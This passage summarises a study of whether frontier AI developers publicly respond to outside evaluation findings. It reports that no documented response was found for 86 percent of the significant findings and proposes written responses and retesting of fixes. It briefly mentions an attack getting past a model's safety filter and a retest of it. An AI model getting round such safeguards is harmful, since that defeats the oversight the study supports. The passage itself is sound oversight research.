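Even a clear and complete report does little good if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies respond to outside findings.

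The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that concerned identifiable models or developers and might be credible safety hazards under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

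The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86 percent. They found some government policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, but binding action in only one case.

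The 154 would include any flaw that a developer fixed quietly, and any case where it announced a new filter without crediting the outsider who prompted it, so the figure doesn't show that companies ignored 86 percent of serious findings. Developers may have good reasons for saying little, since a detailed account of a fix can help attackers look for other flaws. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. An auditor would treat this as missing evidence, like a run list the assessor never received, and not as proof of neglect.

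It is still a bad result for anyone who relies on these companies, because outsiders can't tell whether a company quietly fixed a problem or ignored the warning. A documented response doesn't prove that the problem was fixed, either. For example, AISI could not verify OpenAI's final changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards.

The researchers compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the fixes. As a first step, an assessor's contract could give the developer 30 days to answer each finding in writing and let the assessor publish the answers in an appendix, which would show whether anyone had retested the fix. For example, if the developer of M-4 says it has blocked an attack that got past its filter, the entry might read: "Developer reports a fix on December 1. We repeated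 the attack 50 times on December 3, and it succeeded twice."
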